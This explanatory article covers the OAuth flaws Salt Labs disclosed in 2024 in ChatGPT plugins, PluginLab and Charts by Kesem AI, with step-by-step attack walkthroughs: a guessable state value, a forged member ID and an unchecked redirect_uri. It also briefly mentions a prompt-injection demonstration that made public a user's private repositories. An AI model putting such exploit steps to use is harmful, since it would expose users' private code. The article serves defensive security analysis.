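# The OAuth flaws Salt Labs found in ChatGPT plugins, disclosed in March 2024

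## What were ChatGPT plugins, and how did they reach a user's other accounts?

On 13 March 2024 Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, disclosed three kinds of flaw in the process that connected ChatGPT plugins to users' accounts. An attacker could have used them to install a plugin on someone else's ChatGPT account, or to read a stranger's private code on GitHub, where many programmers and companies keep their software. Carmel (2024) gives the technical details in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* and reports that the companies he names had already fixed the flaws.

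A ChatGPT plugin was a web service, run by a company or programmer other than OpenAI, that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. A language model on its own can only produce text from what it learned in training, so it cannot look up today's air fares or open a private file. OpenAI's March 2023 launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, presented plugins as the remedy and explained how to make one. The developer needed an API (a set of web addresses that accept requests from other programs) and two files describing it. The first, the manifest, was a short file at a fixed location on the plugin's domain. It contained the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, and a setting for how users should sign in. It also linked to the second file, an API specification, which listed the requests the service accepted and the data each one needed.

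In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) describe how plugins worked, using the travel site Kayak as one of their examples. Once a user had enabled the Kayak plugin, ChatGPT added the plugin's description and the list of requests it accepted to the model's input. If the user then asked for a flight, the model selected Kayak based on that description and extracted the departure point from the prompt. ChatGPT sent these details to Kayak's server, which ran the search and returned the data, and the model used the data to write a reply. The request could also include information the user had not typed, such as their country and state. ChatGPT handled nearly all communication between the user and the plugin, and logging in was one of the few times the two interacted directly.

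OpenAI gave the first users access to ChatGPT plugins from a waiting list on 23 March 2023. Twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, had built the first third-party plugins. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began a week-long rollout to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who could choose plugins from a Plugin Store. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is rolling out ChatGPT plugins to Plus subscribers* put the number available at more than 70. By 6 June, Iqbal and colleagues were able to collect 268. In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) counted 1,038. They monitored the store from November 2023, when it stopped accepting new plugins, until it closed in April 2024. About a tenth of the plugins were tools for programmers.

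OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and set rules, such as requiring them to use encrypted connections and to ask for confirmation before a request that might change a user's data. Iqbal and colleagues considered these rules a step in the right direction but insufficient, and called the review process "frail", based partly on their own analysis and partly on anecdotes from developers. OpenAI's testers had also tried out attacks before the launch, and found that plugins without safeguards could slip instructions to the model, send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received. Those published examples all concern what a plugin might do after a user has connected it, which is a separate problem from the older one of connecting it.

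### Three accounts, two links

A plugin that searches public flight data doesn't need to identify the user. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list manager, sets the sign-in method to "none". A plugin that opens private files does need to identify the user, but OpenAI passed on only identifiers that lasted no longer than a day or a single chat, so such a plugin needed its own user accounts.

AskTheCode, a plugin of this sort, answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories, the project folders in which GitHub stores code. Dan, the example user in Carmel's post, has three accounts after installing it. He opened his ChatGPT account with OpenAI and his GitHub account himself. AskTheCode created the third during installation, a plugin account that sits between the other two and that he could easily forget he has.

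OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password, connects the three. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard's next version, describes it as a way for an application to obtain limited access to a protected resource after an approval step. Dan's installation uses OAuth twice, once to give ChatGPT access to his plugin account at AskTheCode and once to give AskTheCode access to his GitHub account. AskTheCode stores the GitHub credential.

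ChatGPT never needs the GitHub credential under this arrangement, because it sends requests to AskTheCode, which then sends requests to GitHub. The weak point is Dan's plugin account, since anyone who gains the use of it can read his private repositories without his GitHub password or access to his ChatGPT account.

AskTheCode's makers used PluginLab, a framework for building ChatGPT plugins, so they did not have to write all the sign-in code themselves. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducting Github, Gitlab and Microsoft OAuth for plugins*, PluginLab advertised a free login portal that a developer could connect to GitHub, Google or Microsoft in a few minutes.

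### How Dan installs AskTheCode

Plugins used OAuth's authorization-code flow. The steps below combine Carmel's account of AskTheCode with OpenAI's instructions for plugin developers, as given in a Chinese-language copy, *OAuth ChatGPT聊天插件认证*.

In OAuth, the "client" is the party that receives access, in this case ChatGPT. Before any user installs a plugin, its developer gives OpenAI a client ID, which is public, and a client secret, which works as a password between the plugin's server and OpenAI's.

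1. Dan chooses to install AskTheCode. ChatGPT sends his browser to AskTheCode's sign-in page, and the web address of that page carries several values along with it. The redirect_uri is the return address, a page on ChatGPT's own site to which the browser should later bring the authorization code. The state parameter is a value that ChatGPT should invent afresh and tie to Dan's browser session.

2. AskTheCode creates Dan's plugin account and asks him for access to GitHub. He approves, and AskTheCode stores the resulting GitHub credential. This is the AskTheCode–GitHub link, and it takes place inside the other one.

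3. AskTheCode generates an authorization code that stands for Dan's plugin account. It sends his browser back to the redirect_uri with the code and the unchanged state in the address.

4. ChatGPT compares the returned state with the one it issued. If the two differ, or the state has expired, the linking should fail.

5. ChatGPT's server now contacts AskTheCode's server directly, without Dan's browser. It sends the code, the client ID, the client secret and the redirect_uri again. AskTheCode checks them and returns an access token.

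6. From then on ChatGPT attaches the access token to every request it makes for Dan. When he asks about a private repository, AskTheCode recognises his plugin account from the token, fetches the files with the stored GitHub credential and sends back what ChatGPT needs for an answer.

The nesting in step 2 could fail even without an attacker. In another forum thread, *GitHub App Redirection Issue with ChatGPT Plugin Authentication*, a developer describes a plugin that sent each new user to GitHub halfway through the installation. If the user had already installed the developer's GitHub app, GitHub showed them its installation page and never sent them back, so the connection to ChatGPT stayed unfinished.

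Carmel's post treats the authorization code and the access token as the same thing to keep the explanation short, though they are different. The code is short-lived, can be exchanged only once for an access token, and passes through the address bar of Dan's browser. ChatGPT then uses the access token, which passes only between servers. The access token may come with a refresh token, which lets ChatGPT get new access tokens without involving Dan again. An attacker who can get Dan to click a link therefore has some chance of interfering with the code, but much less chance of interfering with the token. All three flaws that Salt Labs found concern the code.

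The code also has to identify Dan, because nothing else in step 5 does. In *How can I make authenticated Plugin?*, one developer pointed out that the request from ChatGPT contained no information about the user, and asked how the plugin's server could know whose token to return. The reply was that the plugin should have recorded which user each code belonged to when it generated the code. So if a plugin issues a code for the wrong person, ChatGPT gets a token for the wrong person, and no later step corrects the mistake.

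A developer working on GPT Actions, the feature that succeeded plugins, worried in *How to validate OpenAI calling /token for actions* that anyone could send a token request and collect a token. The client secret prevents that, since only OpenAI and the developer know it. But ChatGPT adds the secret to any code that reaches it through an installation, including a stolen code. A thief with Dan's code can start his own installation, insert Dan's code, and let ChatGPT exchange it for a token. Carmel's shorthand is therefore fair enough, since in practice stealing the code was as good as stealing the token.

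Two further checks protect the code on its way, each made by a different party. The plugin is responsible for checking the redirect_uri. Before it issues a code, it must confirm that the return address matches the one it has on file for ChatGPT, or it may send the code to an address an attacker has written into a link. The current security guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth, is the *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, of January 2025. It requires an exact match between the two addresses, with one narrow exception for apps that run on the user's own device.

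OpenAI had to generate a state value that nobody could guess, and ChatGPT had to check that value when it came back. Otherwise, ChatGPT could not distinguish a code that Dan had requested from one that somebody else had obtained and sent to him. OpenAI told plugin developers that it required the state parameter for security reasons, and the developers had to return it unchanged.

### Who issues the codes

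Most people have encountered OAuth through a "Log in with Google" button. Google issues codes and tokens to a smaller website or app. If either party is careless or dishonest, it is probably the website or app. Google can register the apps that request access, limit what they receive and cut them off, and its security engineers maintain the part of the system that issues credentials.

Plugins reversed this arrangement. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the change an "OAuth role reversal" in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, a study of services that link many outside apps to one central account, such as Amazon Alexa, Google Home and ChatGPT with plugins. The large firm now receives the codes, and the outside app, which almost anyone can publish, issues them. In Dan's case, OpenAI has the small website's old role and AskTheCode has Google's.

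Only one of Dan's two links works this way. On the other, GitHub, a large and experienced firm, issues credentials to AskTheCode, a small developer, which is the usual arrangement. AskTheCode therefore both issues and receives credentials, and GitHub's care with its own codes does little to protect Dan if AskTheCode gives somebody else a code for his plugin account.

One problem with the reversal was inexperience. Hundreds of developers who wanted to offer a small service inside ChatGPT had to run a system that issues credentials, a job that app developers could previously leave to Google or Facebook. OpenAI's field names can't have helped. In its manifest, "client_url" was the page where the user gave permission, while "authorization_url", which sounds like that page, was the address from which ChatGPT collected the access token, as one forum member had to explain to another in *OAuth via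 different website*. A handful of forum threads proves little about the average plugin developer, since those who understood OAuth had no reason to ask, but the questions are basic and came from people building the part of the system that had to be right. A framework such as PluginLab could do this work for them, but it made many plugins depend on one company's code.

The other problem is that a developer may act in bad faith. A platform can inspect a plugin's manifest, but it cannot see inside the server that issues the codes, which belongs to the developer. Luo and colleagues point out that such a server can work properly while the platform reviews the app and change afterwards. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but it is hard to see how it could have enforced this when the change was on the developer's server.

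The access at stake was usually broad, too. OAuth lets the client request narrow permissions through a value called the scope, but Luo and colleagues found that apps on platforms of this kind mostly grant full access. OpenAI's sample settings for plugin developers left the scope blank.

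## What were the three flaws, and how could each have been exploited?

All three flaws let an attacker use one person's authorization code in another person's ChatGPT account. The flaw in ChatGPT let an attacker put his own code into a victim's account, which exposed whatever the victim typed from then on. With the flaws in PluginLab and in plugins such as Charts by Kesem AI, he could obtain a victim's code and use it in his own account to reach data the victim already had available through the plugin.

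### ChatGPT: an installation the victim never began

At the end of an installation, the user's browser opened a callback page on ChatGPT's site, with the plugin's identifier and the authorization code in the address. ChatGPT then installed the plugin without any further prompt. Carmel found that ChatGPT did not reliably check whether the person opening the page had started the installation. It used a state parameter, but the value was not random, so an attacker could guess it.

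To exploit this, the attacker needed a plugin of his own. He ran the server that issued its codes, so he could get one for his own plugin account at any time. He put that code and the plugin's identifier into the address of the callback page and sent the link to the victim. The victim had to click it while logged in to ChatGPT, as SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* points out. ChatGPT then installed the plugin on the victim's account without asking for confirmation, using the attacker's credentials. The link led to OpenAI's real domain, so a victim who checked the domain would have seen nothing wrong.

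This attack works by giving the victim the attacker's own credentials. Carmel compares it to a website with a "Login with Facebook" button, where the same trick logs the victim in as the attacker. He says many OAuth developers don't consider this a security issue and so don't protect against it. They should, because the victim might save their bank details to an account that the attacker controls, as Hardt (2012) explains in *OAuth 2.0*, the standard also known as RFC 6749. With ChatGPT, the attacker would want the victim's messages.

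It is less clear how many messages the attacker would have received. According to Carmel, the plugin could tell ChatGPT to forward almost any chat data, which might include passwords. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker would receive any message the victim typed, but Carmel says only that messages "may be" transferred. The number would have depended on how often an overly broad plugin description led ChatGPT to call the plugin.

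Hardt requires that an attacker have no more than one chance in 2^128 of guessing the value that protects against this attack, and that the value be tied to the user's browser session. Carmel mentions only the first requirement, but the second matters just as much. If ChatGPT had issued random values without tying them to a session, an attacker could have started an installation, received a valid value and put it in the victim's link.

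ChatGPT's check may have been even weaker for a time. *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*, a Japanese blog post, reproduces OpenAI's sample code for a plugin with OAuth, which sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a code but no state. In the forum thread *oAuth not working anymore with plugins*, a developer whose plugin had stopped working wrote that the state parameter "wasn't required before". Another developer, in *"Error forwarding auth" when handling oauth flow for ChatGPT plugin*, had an installation fail with an empty state, but traced the failure to the format of his server's reply in the later token exchange. ChatGPT had apparently reached that exchange without a state value. If so, ChatGPT was sending out a state value without requiring it back, and an attacker would not have needed to guess it.

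### PluginLab: a code for anyone who asked

An attacker could exploit PluginLab's flaw without the victim clicking anything. When someone installed AskTheCode, a page in their browser requested an authorization code from PluginLab's server and identified the user by a "member ID". The server returned a code for whichever member ID the request contained, without checking who had sent the request.

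Hardt says that the server must verify the identity of the user whose access it is granting before it issues a code. The standard doesn't specify a method, but gives a password or an existing login session as examples. PluginLab's server could have taken the identity from the user's login session and ignored any other member ID in the request.

Suppose an attacker knows the email address that Dan used for AskTheCode. Carmel describes how he could get from there to Dan's private repositories:

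1. The attacker works out Dan's member ID, which is the SHA-1 hash of his email address. He can calculate it himself, or he can send the address to another part of PluginLab's server, which returns the ID along with other data.

2. He begins installing AskTheCode on his own ChatGPT account. His browser prepares the request for a code, with his own member ID in it.

3. He intercepts the request and replaces his member ID with Dan's. The request comes from his own browser, so he doesn't need access to Dan's computer or network.

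4. PluginLab's server returns a code for Dan's plugin account, and the attacker passes it to ChatGPT. The state is valid, because he really did begin this installation.

5. ChatGPT exchanges the code for an access token. The attacker's ChatGPT account now has a connection to Dan's plugin account.

6. The attacker types "Give me a list of all the private repositories". ChatGPT passes the request to AskTheCode, which uses Dan's stored GitHub credential to fetch the answer.

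Salt Labs demonstrated the attack on a GitHub account in the name of Dan Brown. Carmel's post includes a screenshot from the attacker's ChatGPT account that shows a private file from that GitHub account. The victim did not have to do anything during the attack, but must already have installed AskTheCode and given it access to GitHub.

SecurityWeek described this as taking control of the victim's GitHub account, which goes further than Carmel's description. The attacker gained only the plugin account, not the stored GitHub credential. Still, private repositories can contain passwords and keys for other systems, so an attacker who read them could do serious damage.

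The flaw was in PluginLab's framework, so it affected dozens of other plugins too. Carmel names ScholarAI, ChatOCR and ShowNotes among those built with PluginLab. An attacker's access would have depended on what each plugin stored or had permission to open.

#### Why the hash hid nothing

An attacker who knew Dan's email address could instantly calculate his member ID, which was the SHA-1 hash of that address. The SHA-1 hash function turns an input of any length into a 160-bit string that looks random, but it always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can run it.

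The attacker started with the input, so did not need to work back to it from the hash, which is the step that is impractical with what are usually called "one-way" functions. A newer hash function would have had the same problem.

Hashing also does little to hide an input that is easy to guess. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes this point about privacy in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). Someone who has a hash can try likely email addresses or phone numbers until one matches. The FTC cites an earlier demonstration that such guessing could recover a Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

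Even if member IDs had been random and harder to guess, PluginLab's server would still have returned them to anyone who supplied an email address. The deeper mistake was treating a member ID as proof of identity. The ID only specifies which account a request is about, so the server also needed to check that the sender was allowed to use that account.

### Charts by Kesem AI: a code sent to the attacker

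The third flaw involved the redirect_uri, the return address written into a sign-in link. Carmel's example is the plugin Charts by Kesem AI, whose sign-in page accepted any return address. He says his team found the same flaw in other plugins.

An attacker could start an installation, copy the link ChatGPT produced, replace ChatGPT's callback address with a page on his own server, and send the altered link to a victim. When the victim clicked it, Kesem AI issued a code for the victim's plugin account and sent the browser to the attacker's page with the code in the address. Carmel describes the transfer as automatic. A victim not already signed in would presumably have had to sign in first on Kesem AI's genuine page.

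This attack was well known. Hardt had described it almost step by step in 2012, including how the attacker starts his own session and alters the link.

OpenAI's own sample code did not check the return address either. The version in *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた* reads the redirect_uri from the incoming request, adds the code to the end and shows the user the result as a link. The sample was plainly a toy that used "abc123" as the code for every user, and a competent developer would have known to replace much of it. But in the forum thread *Updating ChatGPT Plugin to Use 'State'*, a developer updating a plugin posted the same lines as his own code and asked what to change. The person who replied told him to add the state parameter but did not mention checking the address. Nobody has shown that Kesem AI copied the sample, but copying is one way several plugins could have ended up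 with the same flaw.

#### Why checking the domain was not enough

Some plugins did check the return address, but only its domain. Carmel says an attacker could get around this by changing the path, the part of the address after the domain, to point to a malicious plugin of their own. This worked because every plugin's callback page was on ChatGPT's domain. According to OpenAI's instructions, as copied in *OAuth ChatGPT聊天插件认证*, only the plugin identifier in the path differed.

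Carmel doesn't spell out the steps, but they follow from how ChatGPT completed an installation. A note-taking plugin, for example, might accept any return address on ChatGPT's domain. The attacker sends the victim a link to the note-taking plugin's sign-in page, with the return address set to the ChatGPT callback page for the attacker's own plugin. Because that page is on ChatGPT's domain, the note-taking plugin accepts it and issues a code for the victim's account. The victim's browser takes the code to the callback page, and ChatGPT sends it to the attacker's server to exchange it for a token.

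A proper state check would make this harder, since ChatGPT should reject a callback for an installation the victim never began. But the attacker could persuade the victim to start installing the malicious plugin, then send the browser to the note-taking plugin's sign-in page with the genuine state value. The IETF calls this family of attacks "mix-up" attacks, in which a client sends one service's code to another. Luo and colleagues warn that an untrusted app can exploit the account-linking system it shares with other apps.

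Hardt recommended in 2012 that services register the complete return address, or at least everything up to and including the path. The IETF's *oauth-security-topics*, a June 2023 draft, required an exact match, so this was established advice by the time Salt Labs examined plugins that summer.

### How a stolen code worked without the client secret

The attacker did not have the client secret, but ChatGPT would add it if he put the stolen code into his own plugin installation. The IETF calls this an authorization code injection attack.

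The state check does not stop the attacker, because he is completing an installation that he began. But Hardt also requires the plugin's server to confirm that the redirect_uri ChatGPT sends with the code is identical to the one in the original request. In the Kesem AI attack the two would differ, since the code was issued for the attacker's address and ChatGPT would send its own. A server that compared them would refuse the exchange. The IETF reports that providers very often skip this comparison, "maybe because it doesn't seem to be security-critical". OpenAI's sample code checked the client ID, the client secret and the code, but not the redirect_uri.

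Carmel says an attacker could use the code from Kesem AI to take over the account in the same way as with PluginLab. If the attacker had to go through ChatGPT, Kesem AI's server was missing the second check as well as the first. But the code in Carmel's example begins like a JSON Web Token, a signed credential that many services accept directly. If Kesem AI's server accepted the code directly, the attacker would not have needed to exchange it. Carmel doesn't say which was the case.

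### Why this was not prompt injection

To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker would change an address or an identifier, and ordinary web software would accept it. None of them required prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Training the model to resist malicious instructions would therefore not have prevented any of the unauthorized connections.

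In the AskTheCode attack, the model worked as intended when it received a normal request for a list of repositories from a user whose account appeared to have permission. Of the three flaws, the one in ChatGPT is closest to prompt injection, because the attacker's plugin needed a description that would lead the model to send it messages. But the description mattered only after the plugin was installed, and the installation did not depend on the model.

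### Which check stops which flaw

The table below compares the checks. Answers marked "inferred" follow from RFC 6749 and the IETF's later guidance, RFC 9700. Carmel does not state them.

| Check | Who makes it | ChatGPT | PluginLab | Charts by Kesem AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random state, tied to the browser session | ChatGPT | Stops the attack | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
| Verifying the user before issuing a code | Plugin or its framework | No effect (inferred) | Stops the attack | No effect (inferred) |
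| Exact redirect_uri match before issuing a code | Plugin or its framework | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Stops the attack |
| Same redirect_uri when exchanging the code | Plugin or its framework | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Stops the exchange through ChatGPT, but not the theft of the code (inferred) |

In the Kesem AI attack, the victim really was the one signing in, so verifying the user would not have helped. PluginLab's server issued the wrong person's code for the correct address, so checking the return address would not have helped there. In the attack on ChatGPT, the attacker ran the plugin's server and could ignore every check the plugin was supposed to make.

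The IETF also recommends PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a newer protection. The client creates a secret for each login, sends a value derived from it at the start, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so the service can check that the same session began and finished the login. PKCE defeats many attacks that use stolen codes, but it probably would not have been enough here. PluginLab's server would have issued Dan's code within the attacker's own session, so the secret would have matched. In the Kesem AI attack, the attacker wrote the victim's link and could have included the value from his own session, a limitation the IETF acknowledges. In the attack on ChatGPT, the attacker's own server would have checked the secret, so PKCE would have helped only if ChatGPT itself refused to continue without an installation in progress.

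## How were the flaws fixed, and how serious were they?

By 27 February 2024 OpenAI, PluginLab and Kesem AI had all fixed the flaws that Salt Labs reported to them, according to Carmel. He gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2023 | Salt Labs finds the flaw in ChatGPT |
| 10 July 2023 | Salt Labs sends OpenAI the technical details |
| September 2023 | Salt Labs finds the flaws at PluginLab and Kesem AI and reports them to both companies |
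| 27 February 2024 | With the fixes in place, Salt Labs sends all three companies a draft of its post |
| 13 March 2024 | Salt Security publishes the post and a press release |

The timeline doesn't date the fixes. Salt Security (2024) wrote in the press release that the companies had fixed everything "quickly", but OpenAI could have taken anything from a few days to seven and a half months. SecurityWeek reported only that the patches came "at some point in the following months".

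### When did OpenAI fix ChatGPT?

OpenAI needed to replace its guessable state value with a random one. Yaniv Balmas, Salt Security's vice president of research, confirmed in TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* that OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but he did not say when. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum give some evidence of the timing.

According to one developer, ChatGPT stopped installing plugins that didn't return the state parameter on 12 July 2023, two days after Salt Labs sent its report. The developer had noticed this while testing a plugin and was unsure whether the rule also applied to plugins already in the store. OpenAI then emailed plugin makers. In *State implemented but got*, someone who managed a group of plugins wrote that all the group's members had been warned to support the state parameter within 30 days or be removed from the store.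 The group had made the change about a week earlier, before OpenAI documented it. By 21 July, developers were helping each other with the code in *Updating ChatGPT Plugin to Use 'State'*.

The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Salt Labs, but none of these developers mentioned Salt Labs or knew of a reason for the change. The new rule is also not a complete fix, since ChatGPT could have required a value to be returned while still issuing guessable ones.

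Carmel's post has a better clue to the new values. The sign-in link he prints for Charts by Kesem AI includes a state value in the format of a version 4 UUID, an identifier that programs normally generate from 122 random bits. If ChatGPT generated it that way, nobody could have guessed it. The link has no date, but Salt Labs found the Kesem AI flaw in September, so OpenAI may well have switched to random values by then. The link doesn't show whether ChatGPT also tied each value to the user's browser session.

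ChatGPT seems to have been checking the state value by autumn 2023. In *Assistance Needed with ChatGPT Plugin state Param Error*, a thread last active on 5 November 2023, one developer told another that a failed login meant the state was "either wrong or empty".

Some weeks after the July change, plugins that used OAuth also stopped accepting new logins. In the thread *Plugin oauth token flow may have changed*, some users suspected PluginLab, whose staff replied that the fault was OpenAI's and also affected plugins built without PluginLab. Nobody in the thread explained the cause, so the outage doesn't help to date the security fix.

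### What did PluginLab and Kesem AI change?

Carmel says PluginLab acted very quickly and fixed its problems completely, but doesn't say how. At a minimum, its server had to start checking who was asking for a code. Since the plugins built on PluginLab got their codes from its server, the company could presumably protect them all without waiting for dozens of developers to update their software.

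There is even less information about Kesem AI. Carmel only thanks the company for fixing the flaw. He found the same flaw in other plugins, but he doesn't name them, and his timeline doesn't mention any reports to their developers. Salt Security says in its press release that "all issues" were fixed, but it is unclear whether that includes the unnamed plugins.

Carmel also asked OpenAI to add a sentence to its developer instructions about the importance of checking the redirect_uri. He was still asking for this when he published the findings in March 2024, eight months after his team first contacted the company.

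### Did anyone exploit the flaws?

Salt Security reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. PluginLab said, in a statement that Carmel quotes, that its internal investigation of its own flaw had found that "no user data has been compromised". It also sent its users a notice saying so.

As an outsider, Salt Labs presumably could not search the companies' server logs, so its statement means little more than that it had not come across any victims. But a security company gets more attention for a flaw that criminals have used, so Salt Labs had no obvious reason to play down any attacks.

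PluginLab could search its own logs, but it had an interest in the result and did not explain how it reached its conclusion. The attack would have been hard to spot because it consisted of a normal-looking request for a code, followed by normal-looking questions about somebody's files. To recognise it, PluginLab would have needed to know who was behind each request, which its server had failed to check.

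OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment, and Carmel quotes no statement from it about past abuse. Its records might have shown whether anyone had exploited the flaw in ChatGPT, because every attack ended with an installation on OpenAI's site. They would have been less useful for PluginLab's flaw, because Carmel notes that an attacker could also communicate with the plugin without going through ChatGPT.

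Balmas told TechTarget that exploitation was possible but "very theoretical", though he expected attackers to catch up eventually. He is probably right that no attacker had exploited the flaws before Salt Labs found them, but the only public evidence is two short statements, and no independent investigator appears to have checked either.

### How much could an attacker have reached?

The exaggerated reports of a GitHub account takeover started with Salt. Carmel wrote in a heading of the post that attackers could "gain control of an organization's account on third-party websites like GitHub". Salt Security wrote that attackers could access a victim's GitHub account. SC Media was more careful and described access to private repositories through AskTheCode.

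Taking over the plugin account did not let the attacker sign in to GitHub as the victim, change the password or lock the victim out.

Some plugins had permission to do more than read a user's data. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a 2023 blog post about prompt injection, demonstrates an attack on Chat With Code, another plugin connected to GitHub. A malicious web page could make the plugin create repositories and switch all of a user's private repositories to public. That was a different flaw, and the post does not say whether Chat With Code used PluginLab. But anyone who took over a plugin account with similar permissions could have changed or exposed the victim's code as well as read it.

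The number of people at risk is unclear. Carmel says that PluginLab's flaw affected "dozens" of plugins but doesn't say how many users any of them had. Dozens was a lot, because most plugins did not link accounts. Embrace The Red found that 51 of the 445 plugins approved at the time used OAuth. If the same share held for the 1,038 plugins that Yan and colleagues later counted, about 120 used it. PluginLab's flaw may therefore have affected a large share of the plugins with access to anything private, though this is a rough estimate.

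Salt's two publications and the reports in TechTarget, SecurityWeek and SC Media don't give CVE numbers for the flaws. These numbers identify flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without them, there is no standard severity score to compare with Salt's description of the flaws as "critical". Companies often don't request a number for a flaw on their own servers, since customers have nothing to install, so the lack of one doesn't mean the flaws were minor.

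Salt also had a commercial reason to choose strong words. It sells software that protects APIs, and its press release ends with a product description and an invitation to request a demo. The technical findings still look sound, because PluginLab acknowledged its flaw and the attacks follow from mistakes that warnings in the OAuth standard had covered for years. The word "critical" seems fair for PluginLab, where an attacker needed only an email address and the victim had no chance to notice the attack. It is harder to justify for the other two flaws, which required the victim to click a link. The attack Carmel describes against ChatGPT itself depends on that click, although TechTarget suggested that the flaw might not have required one.

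The analysts TechTarget interviewed disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Todd Thiemann of Enterprise Strategy Group thought that attackers with this kind of access could "wreak serious havoc". Daniel Kennedy of 451 Research agreed that the redirect flaw needed fixing but called it "a well-trod problem", to be expected when developers rush out products on a new platform. Both can be right, since a familiar flaw can still do serious damage if the compromised account holds a company's source code.

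#### Incident or hazard?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI and uses AI to classify it. The monitor's entry *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* labels the case an "AI incident". Of the 18 articles under that entry, 11 are individually labelled as incidents, six as hazards and one as "complementary information".

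In several of the explanations, "incident" means harm that has happened and "hazard" means harm that plausibly could happen. By that standard this was a hazard, since nobody has identified a victim. Some of the incident labels are based on plain errors. The explanation for one article includes the claim that cybercriminals had used the flaws to steal user data, which contradicts everything Salt and PluginLab reported. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, and these errors are a reason to take that warning seriously when counting AI incidents from the database.

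### Who was responsible for other people's plugins?

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI announced a "bug bounty" program, which paid outsiders $200 to $20,000 for finding flaws in its products (OpenAI, 2023). According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*, it covered ChatGPT, OpenAI's own plugins and plugins the researchers created themselves, but not plugins developed by other people. GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program* lists OAuth flaws among the problems researchers could report.

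The program therefore appears to have covered the flaw in ChatGPT but not those in PluginLab or Charts by Kesem AI, which Salt Labs reported to the companies concerned. This is reasonable if a plugin's developer is easy to reach and answers. But the blogger behind Embrace The Red found that emails to the addresses listed for some plugins went unanswered, and that some of the listed web pages no longer existed. He had also contacted OpenAI at least four times about plugin flaws, with little or no response. He thought OpenAI should fix such problems within ChatGPT so that each developer didn't have to.

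Yan and colleagues, whose count of the store's plugins appeared at ASE 2024, a software engineering conference, encountered the same division on a larger scale. They built their own plugins and recorded the traffic to learn how ChatGPT deployed and called them, and where it handled sensitive data such as prompts, API keys and access tokens. They used what they learned to assess the security of the store's 1,038 plugins.

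They found exposed manifests for 368 plugins, more than a third. Manifests weren't secret, but a stranger could use one to work out what to request from the plugin's server. Access control was supposed to block unauthorized requests, but it was broken in 173 plugins, or one in six. Broken access control is a broad category that covers any case where a server lets people do things they have no permission to do. It includes PluginLab's flaw, but the figure doesn't show how many plugins had the particular flaws Salt Labs found.

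OpenAI told the researchers that the issues were outside its scope. When they checked again on 9 April 2024, they found only partial fixes.

OpenAI's position was partly reasonable, because it could not fix software on other companies' servers. But it decided which plugins could appear in the store, and it used that power in July 2023, when it emailed developers to give them 30 days to support the state parameter. It could have set a similar deadline for checking the redirect_uri. Its reviewers could have tested for that flaw from outside by changing the return address in a sign-in link and seeing whether the plugin accepted it. Broken access control would have taken more work to find, though a small university team managed to check the whole store for it.

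### The end of plugins

OpenAI began closing the plugin system six days after Salt's disclosure. From 19 March 2024, users could not install plugins or start new chats with them, and they could continue existing chats only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

OpenAI was winding plugins down around the time of the disclosure. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, it said the decision was "based on the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders". GPTs are custom versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023. It also said that GPTs could now do everything plugins could, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. Plugins had been in decline since well before the disclosure. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed them from the ChatGPT home screen on 6 November 2023, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said they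 lacked "product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them. OpenAI had known about the flaw in ChatGPT since July 2023, but none of these reports connects the closure with security.

The closure of ChatGPT plugins did not by itself delete the plugin accounts, which were on other companies' servers. A user who had connected AskTheCode to GitHub would still have had a plugin account with a stored GitHub credential, unless the developer deleted it or the user withdrew the permission at GitHub.

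## Do the same mistakes persist in later ChatGPT products and AI agents?

Two of the three mistakes still occur in services built for AI agents. One of them, a careless check of the return address, is common. Nobody seems to have measured how common PluginLab's mistake is.

### GPTs and the missing second article

GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that replaced plugins, could connect to outside services through "actions", which worked much as plugins had. Carmel said that security in GPTs was a major improvement and dealt with most of the problems he had found. The only change he describes is a warning to the user whenever ChatGPT sends data to an outside company.

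Such a warning would have helped against the flaw in ChatGPT itself, because the victim would have seen that an unfamiliar service was about to receive their messages. It would not have helped against the theft of a code from PluginLab or Kesem AI, because the attacker is the one using ChatGPT in those attacks and would approve the request. The current wording in OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* is also weaker than Carmel's description, since it says only that ChatGPT "may ask" for approval, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action.

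The OAuth setup hardly changed between plugins and GPT actions. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* tells developers to enter a client ID, a client secret, an authorization URL and a token URL, and the outside service still issues the authorization code. A developer who forgot to check the redirect URL in a plugin could therefore make the same mistake in an action.

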